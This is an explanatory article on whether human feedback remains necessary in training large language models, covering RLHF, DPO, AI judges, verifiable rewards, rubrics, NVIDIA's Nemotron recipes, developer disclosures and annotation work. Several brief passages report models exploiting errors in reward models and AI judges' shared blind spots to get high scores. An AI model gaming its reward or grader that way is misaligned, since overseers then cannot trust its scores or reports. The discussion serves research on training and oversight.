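# Whether human feedback remains necessary in training and supervising large language models

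## What human feedback is and where people are involved

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Human feedback means people's judgments of a model's output that a developer uses to train or assess the model. A judgment may be a ranking of two answers, a rating, a correction, or a written list of what a good answer contains. In the early 2020s, developers settled on one main method, which was to hire people to compare answers and then train the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn text predictors into assistants that the public could use.

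Since 2025, much of the training signal has come from automatic checks and from other models acting as judges. Some vendors say their systems need no human feedback, no human oversight, or no safeguards against false answers. These are separate claims. A model might learn well without human judges but still need a person to monitor it in use, and even a closely monitored model can give false answers that nobody catches.

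### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, and nothing in its training marks where a helpful answer would stop. In Lambert's example, a base model given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

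Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. After this stage, the model responds to the same opening with a reply about Bush and his two terms, then stops.

Then comes reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Most of the dispute over human feedback is about what that "something" should be. (Everything after pretraining goes by the name of post-training.)

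Training a model to imitate example answers has limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, points out that good example answers are expensive and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### The InstructGPT recipe

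The recipe that became standard came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

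In step one, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. OpenAI's customers had submitted most of the prompts in the project, but the contractors also had to write some for the first version because few customers were typing instructions at that time.

In step two, contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second, smaller network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which estimates how much the contractors would like that answer.

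In step three, the fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model to score higher. So even in the original method, human judgments affected the model indirectly during reinforcement learning, through the reward model's scores.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The largest model's final training took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company made these models, "trained with humans in the loop", the default for developers who used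 its service.

For InstructGPT, "human feedback" meant the preferences of a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed OpenAI's guidelines and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues report that two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and that usually only one contractor labelled each comparison. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Some of those instructions seem to have affected the model's answers. InstructGPT tended to hedge when asked simple questions, and the team suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

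### From comparisons to a training objective

A ranking gives an order, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

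Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or roughly 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. To train the reward model, the developer penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the contractor chose A and about 1.70 if the contractor chose B, in which case training pulls the two scores together.

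The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. Comparisons alone can therefore teach a reward model that one answer is better than another, but they can't establish that either answer is good or true. The standard formula also assumes that all labellers share one underlying set of preferences. Liu and colleagues note that ignoring real differences between labellers can bias the estimated scores.

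With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training (the "policy"), x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E is the average over many prompts and answers. π_ref is the starting model, frozen after fine-tuning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x) over the new model's own answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If the new model is four times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer contributes ln 4, about 1.39, to the average, and with β at 0.1 this subtracts 0.14 from the reward.

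The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model trained to maximize the reward score without restraint will exploit errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues added another term that rewarded the language model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, after they saw reinforcement learning lower its results on several public tests.

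*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it has the same optimum as the objective above. DPO still needs preference labels, so a model can be trained without reinforcement learning and still depend on people's comparisons.

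### Who or what gives the score

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, uses a request to explain opportunity cost in economics as an example of a prompt with no answer key. The response must be judged on whether it is clear, accurate and complete. In RLHF, people compare pairs of explanations, and a reward model trained on their choices gives the score. In AI feedback, also known as RLAIF, another model compares the explanations, usually with written guidance on what to prefer. Its choices are used as preference labels, just as a contractor's would be, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

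An early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harms. Instead, people supplied a short list of principles, the "constitution" of the title. The paper describes its method as a partial replacement for RLHF, which seems right because the principles are a human judgment about what the model should say, which people write down once and AI applies many times. The terms have since become less precise. Lambert remarks that RLHF took its name from human comparisons but that much of the feedback now comes from AI.

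If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, grading its answer takes no human judgment, because the correct answer is 77. A few lines of code extract the model's final number and compare it with the answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, and training on such rewards is called RLVR. Because the code checks only the final number, a model that reached 77 through two cancelling errors would also get a 1. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on known cases. In Lambert's example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth. People may still be involved, because someone has to write the problems and the answer keys or tests, or build the system that generates them.

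Many questions fall between these two. A doctor's advice contains facts that can be right or wrong, but no single answer key captures what it should emphasize or how cautious it should be. For such questions, developers use rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a form in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, a model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

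*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction carries risks. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the formula and recommending the safe dose. Three are important, including explaining why the first correction should be partial. One is optional, and the last covers the pitfall of giving the full amount without mentioning the danger.

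In one version of their method, an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which for this question is 5.3. An answer might apply the formula, use the patient's figures properly and recognise how severe the acidosis is, but then recommend all 780 units. It would meet one essential, one important and one optional criterion, and score 2.0/5.3, about 0.38. A check of the recommended dose alone would have given it zero. Partial credit makes rubrics useful on open questions, but here it also rewards advice that could hurt someone. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a different version, which shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall rating from 1 to 10.

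One OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the scores, and another, GPT-4o, had written the medical rubrics from reference answers, but people were still involved. In a side experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on rubrics that an AI wrote with a reference answer and another on rubrics that an AI wrote without one. The first scored 35.9% on a set of health conversations and the second 32.0%. Training on human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, which the researchers treat as comparable to the 35.9%. They conclude that the expert knowledge in the reference answers matters, even when a model turns it into criteria. The test also came from people. It was part of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark.

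Machine judging is cheap once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, in which the AI judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps. The experts had finished their work before the run began. The paper also notes that rubric scores, unlike unit tests, are not deterministically verifiable. A person can read the criteria, but a model still judges whether an answer meets them.

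In *Lecture 5* of his course, Lambert says that a clear distinction between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice, where developers mix rewards and rubrics. He also says that current models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF.

### Eight places for people

Strictly speaking, "no RLHF" means that the developer did no reinforcement learning on human preference labels. That leaves a good deal open.

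| Where people may come in | What they do | What can stand in for them | Does "no RLHF" rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Write answers for the model to imitate, as the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues did | Another model's answers | No |
| Preference labels | Choose the better of two answers, or rank several | An AI judge | Yes for reinforcement learning; DPO may still use them |
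| Written principles | State in general terms what a judge should prefer | Principles drafted by a model | No |
| Rubrics | Write and weight the criteria for a particular prompt | Criteria drafted by a model, with or without a reference answer | No |
| Test cases | Write problems, answer keys and unit tests | Automatically generated problems and tests | No |
| Evaluation labels | Judge the trained model's answers, or write the criteria for a benchmark | An AI grader | No |
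| Monitoring | Read logs and complaints, look for failures in use, stop the system if necessary | Automatic monitors | No |
| Approval of actions | Permit or refuse a step before the system takes it, such as a payment | Fixed rules or a second model | No |

Some rows are not human feedback in the strict sense. An example answer is a demonstration, and approving a payment is supervision, although a record of approvals and refusals becomes feedback once someone trains a model on it. Still, principles, rubrics and evaluation labels are all human judgments about what a model should produce or has produced. A model trained without RLHF could therefore still rely on human judgment, for example if its developer paid doctors to write ten thousand rubrics for it.

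Methods that replace human feedback can still depend on it indirectly. Training one model to imitate another's outputs (distillation) requires no new human labels, but if contractors ranked answers for the older model, their preferences helped shape what the newer one copies. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) can also overstate human involvement, since a developer may use it for a process in which AI judges made most of the comparisons.

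### False answers and oversight

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but researchers often measure something narrower. Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. The rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Under this definition, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if it is missing from the source text. The measure excludes false answers to general-knowledge questions, which they tested separately. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore describe different kinds of failure.

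InstructGPT still made things up often, even at half the rate. When the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and that some experts, whom it did not name, believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It did add that no hard scientific evidence supported any of this.

A hallucination control is any measure that prevents, detects or flags hallucinations. The developer can have the system fetch documents and answer from them, check that its citations support its claims, or train it to abstain (decline to answer or admit that it doesn't know). Another control is to have a person review answers before anyone relies on them.

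Human oversight means people monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping a system, during development or in use. It is broader than hallucination control because it concerns harmful actions as well as false statements, but narrower because it always involves a person. An automatic citation checker, for example, controls hallucinations without human oversight. An operator who can shut a system down but never reads its answers provides a kind of oversight, but would not notice a wrong dose of bicarbonate.

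### Four meanings of "necessary"

People who argue over whether human feedback is still necessary often mean different things by "necessary". Some mean that a capability could not appear without human feedback. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and one exists for some capabilities. Lambert describes DeepSeek's R1-Zero, in which reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no prior fine-tuning on example answers, produced step-by-step reasoning. This example covers reasoning on problems with checkable answers, but not skills such as bedside manner.

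More often, the claim is that a model could be trained without human feedback but would be worse. How much worse depends on the task, the alternative to human feedback, and who judges the result. InstructGPT outperformed GPT-3, which is strong evidence that training on human judgments works better than training on no judgments at all. But the experiment didn't test an AI judge in place of the contractors, so it can't show that the judgments had to be human.

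Confidence in safety is a different kind of need because it concerns what people have grounds to believe about a model, and a model could be safe without anyone knowing it. Suppose AI judges supply all the training labels, and similar judges then grade the finished model. If they share a blind spot, the model can learn to exploit it and still get excellent grades. Human judgment might therefore be needed as an independent check even if it is dispensable in training, at least until another check has been shown to be reliable. People have blind spots too, so the usefulness of a human check depends on how well the checker can spot the error.

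Finally, the law can make human involvement necessary. If a statute requires that a person be able to halt a system that screens job applicants, the employer needs such a person however well the system performs. But complying with the statute does not show that the person would recognise a bad decision in time to stop it.

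## What developers disclose about their training and what they pay people to do

Some developers report that they still use RLHF. The most detailed recent account comes from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains language models and releases them for anyone to download. Its *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an "alignment teacher" that the company trained "primarily using RLHF", partly on newly collected preference data. Companies that keep their models closed disclose far less, usually a sentence or two, and it is easy to read too much into them.

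### Recipes before 2026

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta still had annotators compare the model's answers over several rounds, and it trained on their choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). The Allen Institute for AI also used DPO for Tülu 3 that year, but it had OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, judge the pairs of answers. It then added a stage of training on automatic checks, which it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1 (2025) also learned reasoning from automatic checks, and the related model R1-Zero was trained with little else. R1 then went through a last round of reinforcement learning in which reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

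Later in 2025 the Allen Institute went further with the reasoning version of Olmo 3. It built each preference pair by labeling a large model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse. Nobody had to compare the two answers, because the large model's is usually better.

A developer can therefore make a usable model without buying preference labels. But GPT-4o, the judge for Tülu 3, had itself been trained on human feedback, so the recipe saved one laboratory the expense of human feedback but still relied on it indirectly.

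### How human labels enter the Nemotron models

NVIDIA post-trained Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), a small model with 30 billion parameters, in four steps. It fine-tuned the model on more than 18 million examples, ran reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, ran RLHF, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

The human labels entered at the RLHF step, through the reward model. This was a generative reward model, meaning a language model that first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and then scores them. NVIDIA built it from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, nearly eight times the size of the model it was to judge. It trained this judge on three kinds of data:

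- HelpSteer3, a set of human judgments that NVIDIA released in 2025, with just over 40,000 comparisons.
- Part of a public set of about 140,000 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. NVIDIA used only the part whose terms allowed commercial use.
- Synthetic comparisons about safety.

Each answer in these data has a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. Each pair also has a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The reward model earned its own reward by predicting those numbers:

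R = −10 · (format error) − |error in rating 1| − |error in rating 2| − |error in ranking|

Suppose people rated the two answers 4 and 2 and ranked the pair 2. A reward model that predicts ratings of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3 loses one point for the first rating and one for the ranking, so R is −2. Because a few lines of code can compute this, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the training of NVIDIA's later reward model as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The label is fair, but the predictions are checked against people's ratings and rankings, so the term "RLVR" in a developer's report does not rule out human judgment in the training.

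During RLHF, Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and had the reward model compare each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. With 128 prompts per training step, that makes 2,048 comparisons a step, so after twenty steps the reward model had made about as many comparisons as humans made for HelpSteer3. A modest number of human labels can therefore guide a great deal of training, which is one reason the number of labels a company buys is a poor measure of their influence.

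The answers also grew longer during this training, mostly because Nano wrote more reasoning, which was not given to the reward model. NVIDIA added a bonus for the shorter answers in each group of 16 and reports that length fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

### Specialist teachers

Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, is much bigger, with 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning on a wide mixture of tasks. As the number of task types grew, each batch contained only a few examples of each type, which gave the model a weak signal about each. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models separately, for areas such as software engineering, search, office work and chat, and then merged what they had learned into one model.

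The chat specialist went through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, the team tested it on internal chat benchmarks and put together new data to fix the weaknesses they found. NVIDIA reports that as its models became more capable, they increasingly exploited the reward model, especially when it was smaller or weaker than the model in training. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so NVIDIA built a new reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

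This reward model judges the two answers by written principles if someone supplies them, and otherwise by general helpfulness. The team could therefore change what it rewarded between rounds by rewriting a few sentences, without retraining the reward model. Writing instructions replaced some of the work that once required new comparisons, but people at NVIDIA still had to decide what those instructions should be.

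Human preferences also influenced Ultra before any reinforcement learning. For the chat examples in its fine-tuning data, NVIDIA took prompts from public conversation datasets, used GLM-5 (a model from the Chinese company Z.ai) to generate several answers to each, and selected the best with one of its own reward models.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA mixed RLVR and RLHF in one stage. Software sent each answer to either an automatic check or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trained a new set of specialists, including the alignment teacher. The alignment teacher's training resembles that of Ultra's chat specialist, but each answer is now compared with a fixed answer to the same prompt from Google's Gemma 4, whereas earlier models' answers were compared with other answers from the same model. The reward is the average of scores on separate rubrics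 instead of one overall score. NVIDIA also added training to abstain when unsure and a small penalty for long reasoning.

This blend includes the "newly collected preference data". In its description of the teacher, NVIDIA doesn't specify whether these are a few thousand comparisons or several hundred thousand, or whether they came from contractors or users. Still, in 2026 a well-funded developer that already had automatic checks and strong AI judges available collected more preference data for a model it wanted to be good at conversation.

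The same release includes a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which NVIDIA post-trained using only fine-tuning and RLVR, so NVIDIA does not use RLHF on every model.

### How the teachers' skills reach one model

NVIDIA calls the merging step multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers and doesn't copy answers that the teacher wrote. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the student was a saved copy of the model after 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the same copy from which NVIDIA had branched the teachers. One round goes like this:

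1. The software picks a prompt from one teacher's field, for example a request for advice from the chat data.
2. The student writes a complete answer.
3. The teacher for that field reads the student's answer and, at every token, computes how likely it would have been to write that token itself, given everything before it.
4. The training algorithm compares the teacher's probability with the student's. It makes tokens that the teacher rates higher more likely in future, and tokens that the teacher rates lower less likely.

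The signal for each token is

A = ln p_teacher − ln p_student

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, A is ln 2, or +0.69. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, A is −1.39. Where the two agree, A is zero and nothing changes. Distillation provides a separate correction at each token, whereas an automatic check provides one reward for a whole answer, often after thousands of tokens. The teacher only has to score the student's answer, not generate its own.

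NVIDIA ran this in two stages. In the first, which had 30 steps of 512 prompts, 20% of prompts went to the alignment teacher, 35% to a teacher for agentic tasks (long jobs with software tools), 25% to a reasoning teacher and 15% to one for visual tools. The last 5% went to a frozen copy of the student, which discourages the model from drifting in areas that no specialist covers. In the second stage, which had 40 steps of 1,024 prompts, NVIDIA raised the alignment teacher's share to 30% because chat quality had improved more slowly. Across both stages, the alignment teacher graded answers to roughly 15,000 of 56,000 prompts.

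For the second stage, NVIDIA trained the student towards a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student probability instead of the teacher's probability alone. For the word with a teacher probability of 0.05 and a student probability of 0.2, the blend is 0.17 and A shrinks from −1.39 to −0.16. A cannot fall below ln 0.8, about −0.22, for any token, which keeps a few words with a much lower probability under the teacher than under the student from dominating the update.

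Distillation itself involves no human labeling and no scores from a reward model or test, but the alignment teacher's probabilities reflect what it learned from preference labels.

Some abilities pass from teacher to student better than others. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA measured the share of the gap between the original student and each teacher that the merged model closed.

| Test | Student before | Student after two rounds | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
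|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

According to NVIDIA, the method works when the student already produces the right behaviour some of the time and the teacher only has to make that behaviour more frequent. It works poorly when the teacher has learned something that the student would almost never write. A brief warm-up on the teacher's own examples helped a lot in agentic work. On GDPVal, a test of professional tasks, the merged model scored 46.7 with the warm-up and 35.3 without it. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

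If this explanation is right, learned preferences about tone or when to decline should be among the easier things to transfer, because the student already has those habits in some form. Ultra may have learned some of them from other developers' models, including DeepSeek's, OpenAI's and MiniMax's, which generated many of the example answers in its fine-tuning data. Google says that the training data for Gemma 4, the fixed opponent for the alignment teacher, included human-preference data. Lightning had no RLHF stage, but if its example answers came from models that did, it received some human feedback indirectly. Such a model can be trained without new preference labels, but to show that the whole line of models could have been trained without any, a developer would have to start from a model with no ancestors trained on human feedback.

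### How NVIDIA checked the result

NVIDIA evaluated chat quality in two ways, and the results don't agree well. Its internal benchmark has 3,713 prompts, each with an opponent's answer taken from earlier contests in which people voted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compares that answer with the tested model's, once in each order. On this test, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3%.

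Human voters on Text Arena, LMArena's ranking for text, did not see such a large improvement. Before any adjustment, they rated the older Ultra above Super, at 1445 points to 1413. By the usual conversion, people would prefer Ultra's answer about 55% of the time. The two are about level after adjusting for style (1426 and 1420), and Super leads by 1441 to 1386 after adjusting for factuality. Super's ratings are preliminary and rest on 2,328 votes, with margins of error between 12 and 20 points. Arena visitors also ask different things from the people whose prompts went into the benchmark.

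Even so, a team that had only the AI judge would have concluded that the improvement was large and straightforward. The votes suggest a more mixed result, which depends on how much weight one gives to style and factual accuracy. In this case people's judgments were useful after training, whatever part they played in producing the model.

### What closed companies disclose

Anthropic publishes a safety report, known as a system card, with each major model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it uses data platforms to engage workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means choosing the better of two answers. The sentence is about Anthropic's models in general and doesn't specify how many people do this work or how much of Opus 5's training depended on it.

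A second document, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), is more specific and covers Opus 5 alone. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU began to enforce this on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's summary lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" under both text and images. It doesn't identify whose preferences these are, and they could be AI-generated, an approach Anthropic's own researchers described in *Constitutional AI*. Together, the two documents make it likely that people supplied some of the preference labels behind Opus 5, but they don't show what proportion.

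Anthropic also discloses two other sources of human judgment. It may train on users' chats if the users report feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow it, and on data from employees' use of internal versions of the model.

OpenAI's documents are harder to interpret. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", but doesn't identify who or what decides what counts as a mistake. Elsewhere, the card credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't specify there whether people, reward models or automatic checks do the grading.

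Earlier OpenAI system cards disclosed a little more. The GPT-5 card, as quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, mentioned data that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The training section of the Astra card has no such phrase and gives no other sign of human involvement, but people still help make the model's training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an EU filing dated the day before the Astra card, OpenAI writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped to produce examples of real knowledge work. The filing doesn't mention preference labels, and writing example tasks is different from ranking answers.

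Google lists "human-preference data" among the post-training data for both Gemini and Gemma 4. It uses the same sentence for both families, which suggests standard wording rather than a description of any particular model. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores companies on openness, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed" in its *Google Transparency Report*. The report's scoring guide gives RLHF as an example of a method that involves people annotating new data. Google therefore discloses that it uses human preferences, but not whether it collects them from contractors or users or buys them from somebody else.

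The EU summaries were unlikely to settle the matter because the official form has no heading for paid annotation. Its headings cover public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Anthropic mentions preference data in a general description of its text, and OpenAI lists its vendors under "other sources". The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries for usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*, and gives both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a D+ and NVIDIA's Nemotron family a C+. The lab has found 80 summaries and, by its preliminary count, another 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. Its complaints in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) are mostly about copyright, but it also objects that Google files one document for a whole family of models, even when it trained them in significantly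 different ways.

| Model | Human preference data | Other sources of scores or comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, reasoning version | None in the preference stage | Pairs from a strong and a weak model; automatic checks |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Yes: HelpSteer3 and LMArena votes | Automatic checks, AI judges, synthetic safety comparisons |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | RLHF for the chat specialist | Automatic checks, AI judges, written principles |
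| Nemotron 3.5 Super | RLHF in the main stage and for the alignment teacher, with newly collected preferences | Automatic checks, AI judges, rubrics |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | No RLHF stage of its own | RLVR |
| Claude Opus 5 | "Preference data", without a statement of whose; paid workers do "preference selection" | Not stated in the passages on training data |
| GPT-6 Astra | No mention in the card's training section or the EU summary | "Grading", without a statement of who or what grades |
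| Gemini and Gemma 4 | Yes, according to Google | Not stated in the description of post-training data |

The gaps in the table mean different things. The Allen Institute published how it made the pairs for Olmo 3, so "none" describes the recipe itself. The Astra entry means only that OpenAI didn't mention something in two short passages. Companies have commercial reasons to keep reward sources private, and a firm with a very large annotation programme could publish the same words as a firm with none.

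### What people are paid for now

InstructGPT's contractors mainly wrote and ranked answers. In parts of the Nemotron work, suppliers provide the tasks instead, and AI models write the answers. NVIDIA worked with outside data vendors on search problems that each take 50 to 100 searches to solve, then used models from MiniMax and Z.ai to produce the solutions. For office work, it took assignments from AfterQuery, a supplier of training data, that require the model to read files and produce something like a spreadsheet or a report. A strong AI model again produced the attempts used to train Nemotron. The professionals in OpenAI's EU summary seem to do work similar to that of these suppliers, and the physicians who helped write the criteria for HealthBench did something close to it.

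Designing tasks for models would plausibly become more valuable because a good task with a reliable way to mark it can be used to score thousands of attempts, by current and later models. Ranking two answers gives one bit of information about one prompt. Designing tasks also takes more expertise. Almost anyone can say which of two replies sounds more polite, but it takes an accountant to build a bookkeeping exercise with a hidden error and to recognize when a model has found it.

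Models are also taking over some of the task writing. For financial research, NVIDIA had a model read company filings and generate questions an analyst might ask. It then used repeated answers and voting to check whether the questions could be answered. For competitive programming, its training set included 2,847 problems from past contests, each with a program that marks solutions. People had already written those problems for contestants, so NVIDIA didn't need to commission them.

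Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data, said in October 2025 that it had over 30,000 of them and paid them a total of more than $1.5 million a day. That is an average of about $50 per person per day, so most of them can't have been working close to full time. In June 2025 Meta paid roughly $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had supplied some of the contractors for InstructGPT. The deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta to lead its AI work, so the price is a poor measure of what human labels are worth.

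Companies such as Mercor and Scale make money when AI laboratories believe that people remain necessary, so their own claims to that effect should count for little. Their customers' spending is better evidence, since a laboratory has no obvious reason to buy data that does nothing for its models. But the spending shows only that the laboratory expects the data to be worth the price, and it may be mistaken. A company that spends tens of billions on computers might buy human data for a small expected improvement, as insurance in case its automatic graders are wrong, or because its rivals are buying it. A purchase made for any of these reasons would not show that the data was necessary to make the model.

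In September 2025, however, xAI, the developer of Grok, dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team. It told staff that it was cutting back on generalists and would expand its team of specialists tenfold, so the layoffs fit better with a change in the kind of judgment that laboratories want to buy than with a move away from human feedback. They do suggest that demand for ordinary preference ranking may not be secure.

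Payroll figures can't separate these trends, because someone who builds a tax exercise and someone who ranks two poems are both "annotators". A count of human preference labels per model, year by year, would be far more informative, but the EU summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI don't include one.

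## What mathematics shows about preferences, proxies and false answers

Unlike a company's spending, a proof can sometimes show whether developers could do without human feedback, because it covers every method that meets its assumptions, including untried ones. Most of the debate is then about whether real people and models meet those assumptions.

### Behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

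In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a machine can't work out what people want only by observing what they do, however much it observes. Learning preferences this way would be the most ambitious way to dispense with human feedback, because nobody would have to rank anything.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). That behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because some planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function was.

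Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He may enjoy the suspense and be acting sensibly. He may want money and overestimate his chances. He may want nothing and buy from habit. He may even hate lottery tickets but always do the worst thing by his own standards. All four accounts predict the same purchases, so watching him for another year won't show which is true. The proof shows that the ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew how he would act in every situation.

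The usual remedy in such cases is Occam's razor, which tells the observer to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, "he wants nothing and just behaves like this" does very well, because it needs hardly more program than the behaviour itself, which every account has to reproduce. A sensible account also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the man has the reverse of his real goals and pursues them backwards. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what he wants from what he wants to avoid. (This holds for programming languages in which operations such as "reverse the sign" are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the accounts people would find reasonable are more complex than the silly ones.)

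The observer needs a "normative assumption". This is a belief about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, and it doesn't come from the observations. People must share such beliefs, since they often agree about when a neighbour is being foolish.

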